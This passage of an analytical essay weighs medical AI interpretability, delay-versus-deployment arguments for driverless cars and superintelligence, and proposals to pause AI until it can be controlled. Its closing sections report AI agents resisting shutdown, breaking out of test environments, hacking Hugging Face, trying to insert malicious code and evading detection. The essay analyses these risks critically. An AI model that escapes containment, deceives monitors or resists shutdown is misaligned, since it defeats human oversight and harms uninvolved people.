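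Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that even if the doctors' preference is irrational, designers have to take it into account, because a system can't help anyone if it isn't used. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists said that a tool for marking suspicious areas need not be very accurate, since they would examine the areas themselves.

With different numbers, the opaque system would do better. The paper cites no trial that compared patients' health under the two kinds of system, and it concludes only that the interpretable one may do better. Doctors might also trust an interpretable system too much. According to *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, making models more interpretable does not stop people from following bad advice and sometimes makes them worse at detecting mistakes. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted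 Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that the most consistent influences were whether the AI was correct and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand. The argument is a good reason for a hospital to test both systems with its own doctors, but not to assume that the interpretable one will do better.

### What a doctor gains from reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, ask how understanding a system helps the doctor, leaving aside informed consent and whatever else doctors may owe patients. By critical engagement they mean weighing the system's reasons, somewhat as a doctor would weigh a colleague's, and then keeping or changing one's own view. In their main example, a doctor favours one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns that people of that ethnicity have a higher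 genetic risk of a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

If the system is opaque, a doctor who disagrees with it can only defer or refuse. Lim and colleagues think both choices are bad. Refusing probably means giving the worse treatment, and deferring means acting against her own judgement without knowing where it went wrong, which they call a loss of integrity. That loss is real, but it falls on the doctor, and it would be odd to give a patient worse treatment to spare the doctor that loss.

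Whether reasons also help the patient depends on what the doctor can do with them. Suppose there are two possible treatments, the system picks the right one for 95% of patients and the doctor for 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In every hundred patients, they will disagree on 23, with the system right on 19 and the doctor on four. If she always overrules the system, 15 more patients get the wrong treatment than if she always defers to it. Seeing its reasons is better than always deferring only if it helps her pick out those four patients without overruling the system on too many of the other 19.

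Doctors can also learn things from a system's reasons that help them with later patients. Lim and colleagues mention a model that linked the outcome of an advanced form of resuscitation to creatinine, a substance measured in blood tests. Researchers then developed a new score that includes creatinine to help decide who should receive the treatment.

A model's reasons may also be useless. Lim and colleagues discuss an example from Muralidharan and others in which a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man named Hal, partly because he plays badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may stand for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. This is one of their weaker replies, because the doctor would be guessing what badminton stands for. Elsewhere in the paper, they criticize much the same thing in a second AI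 that supplies justifications for the first one's decisions. They compare it to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend everything she does, and whom no sensible patient would believe.

They do not claim that transparency is necessary, or even preferable overall. It is one benefit to weigh against accuracy and speed. It is worth less in an emergency, when studying the reasons uses up time the patient may not have.

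### Whether explanations added afterwards are enough

A hospital that already has an accurate but opaque system could add post hoc explanations instead of replacing the system. Lim and colleagues would count the system as transparent only if the explanations closely matched what the model did, and they accept that this may be impossible for any opaque model worth using.

Rudin gives examples of how far an explanation can be from what the model actually does. Saliency maps meant to show why a photograph might be of a Siberian husky looked nearly the same as maps meant to show why it might be of a flute. The maps showed which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. She also imagines a simple model that imitates a rearrest score and gives the fact that a person is black as the reason for a prediction. The imitation might predict the score's outputs well even if the score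 uses only age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both in her data.

According to Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold". They think these methods rationalize outputs and satisfy a doctor's wish to engage with the system without helping her understand it. In one study, the methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite 2021 articles by Babic and colleagues and by Ghassemi and colleagues to support a related objection, that an explanation adds a new layer of uncertainty. Durán and Jongsma distrust explanations for much the same reason, but they defend opaque systems.

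*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also received image-based explanations of the predictions.

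AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by more than four percentage points over their baseline without AI when they used the standard model with explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, or by about nine with explanations. Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points, so clinicians who had them still did much worse than they had without AI. Lim and colleagues take the result as a case for better-designed explanations and better training. They may be right, but that would mean adding an explanation is not yet a safeguard.

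Newer studies have mixed results, and many are weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, also from 2026, describes an experiment that deliberately mixed right and wrong advice, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong. But some of the studies it covers found that clinicians relied on the AI too much, especially when they found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

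Studies of AI explanations must include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians more compliant, even a worthless explanation, will raise their accuracy. Researchers also need to know what clinicians would have done without the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which did not test explanations, physicians made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 when they could not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

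Joshua Hatherley doubted in 2022 that explanations could solve the problem, but he now defends them as a partial remedy. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring rely mainly on a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box alone. With the maps, the radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what a doctor would need to do to find her four patients. Hatherley and his colleagues also point out that scientists learn from idealized models they know to be false, and that doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations are often biased. To limit overreliance, they suggest making users record their own judgement, or wait thirty seconds, before seeing the AI's.

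Senoner's and Jabbour's results are compatible if an explanation's value depends on whether the user can check it. When a map marks a possible lesion, a radiologist can examine that spot herself. A highlighted area of the chest may be much less helpful to a hospital doctor, who is not an imaging specialist, in deciding between pneumonia and heart failure. If so, hospitals should test explanations separately for each task and user group, and include cases where the model is wrong.

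Explanations may be more useful to developers, who have time to study many outputs and can change the model. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, answer London with the well-known example of a model that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its test scores were excellent, but an explanation method showed that its predictions depended on snow in the background. Rudin mentions a medical equivalent, a network that used the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which identified the type of machine. Explanations do not always reveal such false clues, though, so a sensible-looking explanation does not prove that a model is sound.

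A readable model also does no good unless somebody reads it. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) gives the example of the QT interval, a part of the electrocardiogram that shortens as the heart beats faster. Doctors correct it for heart rate to judge the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, while Fridericia's uses the cube root. At 100 beats a minute, a measured interval of 360 milliseconds becomes 465 with the first formula and 427 with the second, a difference that can change whether a patient gets a drug. Any medical student could follow either calculation in minutes, but the machine prints only the result, and the doctor may not know which formula it used.

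## The view that waiting costs more lives than deploying

London wants trials before hospitals adopt an opaque system, and Rudin wants developers to look for an interpretable one first. Both take time, and meanwhile people die from causes the system might have prevented. Some writers therefore count delay as a risk and compare the deaths a flawed system would cause with the deaths that would occur during the wait for a better one.

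### RAND's driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is about driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared rules for when the public may start using them. One rule allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while stricter rules require them to be 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying factors such as how quickly the cars would spread and improve and how much people would drive. According to the results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the 10% rule saved more lives in "nearly all conditions" in the short term and in all conditions in the long term.

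RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios for the United States. If autonomous cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles by 2060, they save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, buyers adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer.

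As Kalra and Groves explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the model calculates deaths from assumptions that users supply, including how fast the cars improve, so these figures are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that cars improve through use. Driving software learns from experience of different roads and weather, and in 2017 developers had only small fleets with safety drivers behind the wheel. Wide use would give the software far more miles to learn from.

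A simplified version of the calculation shows what happens if this assumption fails. Suppose that 37,000 people a year would die on American roads without driverless cars, about as many as in 2016, and that the cars' share of miles and their safety each rise by a fixed amount every year.

| Cars go on sale | How much safer than the average driver | Share of miles | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
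| 2020 | 10%, rising to 90% by 2035 | 80% by 2060 | 777,000 |
| 2040 | 90% | 80% by 2070 | 400,000 |
| 2035 | 90%, reached without public sales | 80% by 2065 | 533,000 |
| 2020 | 10%, with no improvement | 80% by 2060 | 89,000 |

The totals for the first two cases are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed travel would grow, but their ratio is about the same. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect by 2035 without selling any, waiting until then would still lead to about 244,000 more deaths, because drivers switch slowly, so a late start leaves fewer driverless cars on the road for decades. But if the cars went on sale in 2020 and never improved, waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect ones would save more than four times as many lives. A regulator who accepts RAND's argument therefore has a good reason to make permission depend on continued improvement.

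Developers can also improve a self-driving car before customers use it. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* describes a plan in which they test the car on tracks, then on public roads with safety drivers, while also simulating a million situations. Customers use the car only after that, and if the accident rate looks too high, developers bring back the safety drivers. The more developers can improve a car this way, the less they need the public to use an early version.

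The 10% rule could also put sober, careful drivers in more danger. It only requires a car to be 10% safer than the average driver, whose record includes the crashes of people who were drunk or half asleep. If careful drivers are the first to buy these cars, deaths could rise in the early years.

Kalra does not recommend the 10% rule outright. She thinks the right answer is "probably somewhere in between", because a bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry and leads to more deaths than a stricter rule would have. She also points out that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimates that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover enough miles without a death to demonstrate their safety, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. So regulators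 may have to allow wide use before they can know whether the cars are safe enough for it. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company working on autonomous vehicles, and says he had no influence on the research.

### A trial stopped early for benefit

RAND had to assume how safe the cars would be, but by 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo had published a safety record. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania, said in NPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025) that the record "almost looks too good to be true". In a New York Times essay, which Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Slotkin compared the situation to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. He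 thinks the evidence for driverless cars creates a similar duty to expand their use quickly.

In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter with 18 other clinicians, including Richard Carmona, a former US Surgeon General. The letter, Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, cites a study in which Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same streets. The signatories want every operator to report its crash rates per mile and where its cars drive, and they want independent auditors to check those reports against police, insurance and medical records. They ask states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with evidence-based rules. They name New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. as places that have blocked the cars or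 are trying to. They also want governments to plan for professional drivers who may lose their jobs.

Schneier also quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who draws the opposite lesson from drug trials and argues that someone would have halted the trial of a new drug involved in so many deaths. This is a poor argument because patients die in most trials of cancer drugs, and the people overseeing a trial want to know whether more patients die with the drug than without it. Slotkin at least makes the right comparison, but his analogy also has problems.

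In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, and an independent board normally checks the results against limits set in advance. Waymo's study instead compared cars that drove where the company sent them with benchmarks for human drivers. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* reports that Waymo employees wrote the study, although other researchers reviewed it before publication. Even a randomized trial tends to overstate the benefit if it stops as soon as the results look striking, because a run of good luck can trigger the stop.

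The evidence is also mostly about injuries. Hospitalogy (2026), a healthcare newsletter supporting the letter, calls the result a "mortality reduction", but the 85% figure counts serious injuries and deaths together, and deaths are much rarer. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied self-driving car safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data "to know anything about fatalities yet". Preventing serious injuries is reason enough to want the cars, but the injury data don't show how many lives they would save.

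A trial of one drug does not justify selling similar drugs, either. Zipper (2026), who criticizes the idea that rules slowing driverless cars are in effect killing people, writes about robotaxis from several companies. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that cities have to decide about Waymo in particular, whose record is known. That is fair, but it means the evidence supports admitting Waymo and has little bearing on its competitors. The clinicians accept this, so they want the other companies to publish comparable data.

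When Waymo's taxis illegally passed stopped school buses, the company issued a recall to update their software. Slotkin told NPR that such mistakes are quick to fix, whereas human drivers make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times a year. Such fixes support RAND's assumption that cars improve through use. But updates also mean that the cars now on the road may run different software from the ones in the study, and a faulty update could reach the whole fleet at once.

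Finally, the "placebo" is human driving on American roads, which The New Republic notes are far more dangerous than roads in other wealthy countries. The signatories also support better roads, speed enforcement and public transport. The more lives these measures save, the fewer would be lost by waiting for driverless cars.

Slotkin's comparison is good enough to support lifting a ban on a company with a strong record, provided that regulators keep checking the company. The comparison does not justify ending human driving, and the letter does not ask for that. Daniel Kraft, who signed the letter, told Hospitalogy that Congress should probably create a transport version of the board that monitors a clinical trial. The board could stop unsafe trials of driverless cars, and could also stop the "human-driver placebo arm" once the benefit is overwhelming. The second power would be much harder to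 justify, because doctors who stop a trial offer the treatment to the placebo group but cannot make those patients take it.

Waymo's record also weakens RAND's case against strict standards. Kalra and Groves considered cars 75% to 90% safer than human drivers to be nearly perfect, and expected that developing them would take a long time without wide use. If the 85% figure is roughly right, Waymo came close to that standard on injuries while still operating in only a few cities. A gradual release, first with safety drivers and then in one city after another, may give developers most of the learning that RAND expected from early mass sales.

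### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he has warned for years could wipe out humanity. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people alive today should want it launched despite that risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines is safe.

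His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year. Average life expectancy is then 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of failure. Launching immediately gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy when

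(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved impossible to treat, life expectancy would rise from 40 to 60 years and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

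Bostrom's general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. A constant yearly risk m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so q/m is the expected number of years multiplied by their quality. A launch is worthwhile when (1 − x)·q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. In the 20-year case, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/60. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit on x would rise from 33% to 1 − 40/(2 × 60), or about 67%.

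The 97% figure is the break-even point between launching now and never launching. But a launch can also be delayed, as a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, and Bostrom uses his later models to look for the best time to launch.

### How long to wait

Suppose that safety research removes a fixed share, g, of the remaining risk each year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in forty dies before it happens. If the risk today is p₀, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, in years from now, is

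t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g).

If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now. With a starting risk of 50% and a successful launch that gives people 1,400 years, the formula gives these results:

| Risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. In the 10% case, the best time to launch is when another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, a gain roughly offset by the people who would die that year and miss a successful launch.

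Under the formula, a 19% chance of killing everyone is still acceptable after nine years of work. Adding a preference for earlier benefits or an aversion to risking one's life usually lengthens the wait, but Bostrom finds that even substantial risk aversion does not change the overall results much.

Bostrom bases his recommended pause on a more detailed model, in which the pace of safety progress changes over time. Before anyone has built a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once such a system exists, they can test it under restrictions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years between building the system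 and fully deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, people should also speed up development so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

Unlike RAND's cars, which improve through public use, Bostrom's AI becomes safer because researchers study it before the public uses it. He offers no data for the burst of progress, and if it did not happen, a short pause would achieve much less.

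The length of the pause should also depend on evidence. In another version of the model, researchers test the system's safety repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. These tests can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk.

A developer also has to be able to pause without being overtaken. Bostrom favours having the leading company use up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that leads are currently only a few months. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to cooperate, and he lists many ways that could go wrong. For example, the pause could come too early, push the work into military programs or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

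### What Bostrom's calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and openly leaves future generations to later work. This omission can determine the answer, because extinction would also prevent every later life. Suppose that for each person alive today, humanity's future is worth F extra years, and that these are lost only if the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives (1 − x)(1,400 + F) and never launching gives 40 + F, so the limit on x becomes 1,360/(1,400 + F). If F is 1,400, the limit falls from 97% to about 49%. If F is 100,000, it is about 1.3%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would also greatly improve the lives of future people would accept a higher limit, but they might still want to wait much longer than Bostrom suggests, since a delay of some decades would make little difference to those future people.

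The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is troubled by this restriction because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the far future matters. He calls the passage announcing it a "deniability clause", which he says lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and then deny that he recommends it. Bostrom does write that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, and philosophers often work out what follows from a view they do not fully hold. But he also ends with "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot, and politicians are more likely to remember the slogan than the restriction.

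Häggström also objects that people care about more than how long and how well they live. He thinks ordinary people would reject as absurd even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. As Häggström points out, this covers only people now alive. Many people also want humanity to continue, and the wishes of living relatives don't cancel that out.

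Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the refusal that Häggström expects. Bostrom models risk aversion with a standard formula in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. At his middle setting, a person would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Yet the same person, with 40 years left, would still accept a risk of death of up to about 93% for a chance at 1,400 years, compared with 97% without risk aversion. People who refuse a 1% risk must therefore place almost no value on the extra centuries, or care about something else that would be lost if everyone died.

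Bostrom considers the idea that about seventy years makes a full life and later years add little. He thinks people believe this because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone's life for another thousand years.

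Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. The heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, whereas a launch would expose everyone to its risks, including those who had refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to a launch. He does not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, but he does not explain who would be entitled to choose the date for everyone else.

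The argument also assumes the benefits. Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing, but it is conservative only if the medicine works and reaches everyone. In his formulas the death rate drops on the day of a successful launch. Yet he doubts that AI slightly short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients. Superintelligence might shorten those steps, but if it could not, many of the people who would die during a delay would die even without one, because the medicine would not reach them in time.

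The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, which would make a higher risk of losing control acceptable. But if the survivors lived under a permanent tyranny, the acceptable risk would be lower.

Progress without superintelligence would also reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. Bostrom considers a scenario in which age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years would now. He does not estimate how likely this scenario is, but a good chance of it would be a strong reason to spend more on research into ageing and to build superintelligence later.

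A mistake in Bostrom's argument would also be harder to correct than one in RAND's. If RAND is wrong about driverless cars, regulators will see it in the crash figures and can take the cars off the road, though some people will already have died. Superintelligence may kill everyone if Bostrom has misjudged the risk of launching it, which would leave no one to reverse the decision.

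## The view that powerful general-purpose AI must wait until it can be controlled

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban superintelligence. But the draft treaty on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let regulators exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles from its limits on AI training (Article IV). Many of those systems are as opaque as chatbots. People who hold this view can accept a machine that nobody understands if people can contain its mistakes and switch it off. They doubt anyone could do this with a general-purpose model more capable than its operators.

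### Why a ward alert is different

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped create modern neural networks, thinks the danger comes from agency. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system becomes a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. By their definition, a classifier has a preference if its designers give one kind of case twice the weight of another. A ward alert might meet that condition, since a hospital may well prefer false alarms to missed deaths. But the alert has almost no knowledge of the world and can only send a warning.

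Bengio and colleagues also describe how a more capable agent could escape control. Developers train it by rewarding results, and it may learn a goal that fits the training tasks but differs slightly from the one they intended. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so the agent may come to resist shutdown. While it is still weaker than the people around it, its best way to avoid shutdown may be to behave well.

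A hospital can turn off a ward alert that does harm, but an agent that escaped control might be impossible to turn off, and it could harm people who never used it and had nothing to gain from it. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider alignment impossible. They think people could solve it by trial and error if humanity could survive the errors, as it did when some pioneers of flight died and others went on to build better planes.

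A widely used model can also fail in many places at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use 1,000 different alerts, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. About ten alerts fail each year, and the other 990 hospitals can learn from those failures. If the hospitals all use copies of one model with the same 1% risk, and any failure affects every copy, the average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 alerts fail together about once a century. Doctors could then go back to working without the alert, but an agent that can copy itself to other computers would be much harder to stop.

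### What each advocate wants to wait for

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are the most pessimistic, argue in their book that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The treaty on the book's website would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require developers to report those above 10²². It limits computing power because inspectors can count operations more easily than they can judge how general a system is. Exemptions, which would need a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council, are necessary because a large medical model might be harmless.

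Bengio and his colleagues argue that because the likelihood of catastrophe is unknown and its severity would be extreme, people should assess the risk carefully before taking it. They would continue developing AI, but only systems without agency. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio urges researchers at these companies to consider quitting, and rejects the argument that each company or country must go ahead because a rival would be worse.

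Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, only partly belongs to this group. In April 2025 he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that very powerful AI systems would be so central to society that it was "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He wanted researchers to develop something like an MRI scan for AI, which could show whether a model tends to lie or seek power. His aim differs from Rudin's because the scan would help developers check a whole model, not help doctors understand each output. Anthropic had by then identified over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small one might contain a billion.

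Amodei's timetable creates a problem for his position. He expected a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Waiting for the scan would therefore mean a delay of three to nine years. He hoped that restricting chip exports to China might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. Anthropic also aimed to detect "most model problems" by 2027, but that is a much weaker assurance than a reliable scan. He did not propose to stop in the meantime: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He favoured light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by June 2026 he was calling for binding regulation and saying that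 transparency alone was no longer enough.

Amodei also distrusts theoretical predictions of disaster. In a later essay, which Häggström quotes, Amodei says that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain which step in the argument fails, and whether the error makes disaster less likely or more likely. This is a fair demand, because the outcome could also be worse than the story predicts.

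### Ten thousand lives against a billion

Suppose a general-purpose system saves 10,000 lives a year but could cause an accident that kills a billion people. If the annual probability of the accident is p, the expected number of deaths is p × 1,000,000,000 a year. This equals the number of lives saved when

p = 10,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000.

If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the system causes an average of a million deaths a year, a hundred times as many as it prevents. By the same calculation, a system that saved a million lives a year could justify a risk of at most 1 in 1,000.

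Nobody has a way to show that the risk is as low as 1 in 100,000. One method would be to build up a safety record. If p is the yearly chance of an accident, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so being 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 accident-free years. Testing many driverless cars at once shortens the wait, but running thousands of copies of an AI model works poorly because they share the same flaws. An accident of this size could also kill many of the people running the test and end it. Developers also replace their models so often that most of the record would come from models no longer in use.

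A developer could instead argue from the system's design, as an engineer does for a bridge, but without the engineer's knowledge of the causes at work. Say that a developer has an argument that the annual risk is 1 in 100,000, and there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake and the risk is really 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the break-even figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possible mistake. To support so small a number, the developer would have to be almost certain of the argument as well as of the model.

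Critics distrust calculations that weigh lives saved against the risk of catastrophe because the inputs are mostly guesses. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence above 10%. If such a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a 10% chance means 100 million expected deaths, and a system saving 10,000 lives a year would need 10,000 years to save that many. If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 1,000, and the system would save that many in about five weeks. No experiment can yet settle which estimate is right.

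Very large stakes can also overwhelm everything else in the calculation. Häggström recalls an earlier claim by Bostrom that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Häggström has said since 2016 that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took that reasoning literally, and he now has the same worry about Bostrom's case for an early launch. Depending on who chooses the numbers, the method can justify nearly any sacrifice for safety, or a gamble with everyone's life. It also ignores who dies, even though the 10,000 people are patients who benefit from the system and most of the billion would be bystanders.

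Bengio's letter says that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", a standard that avoids the break-even calculation but is too strict. Taken literally, it would forbid a system that cured cancer but carried a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe. His proposed safeguard blocks an answer only if the estimated harm exceeds a set threshold, so in practice he accepts some risk. The break-even calculation is more useful for judging how strong a developer's evidence would have to be than for estimating the danger.

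### How much control developers had in late 2026

Developers had no evidence of that strength. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. These actions included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose users had no part in the test.

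These incidents matter because developers should have the most control during tests, though a count of 19 doesn't give a failure rate and the harm was far smaller than the billion deaths in the example. The incidents also weaken Amodei's 2025 claim that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents in the 2026 incidents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. That is evidence of deception, though cheating on a task is very different from seeking power over people.

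The companies' own assessments were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possibly critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models did not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards it set out. In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold. It still planned a broad release, but at first only trusted testers would get the strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed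 for much longer. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to play down the risks, so Pachocki's admission deserves more weight than a reassurance would.

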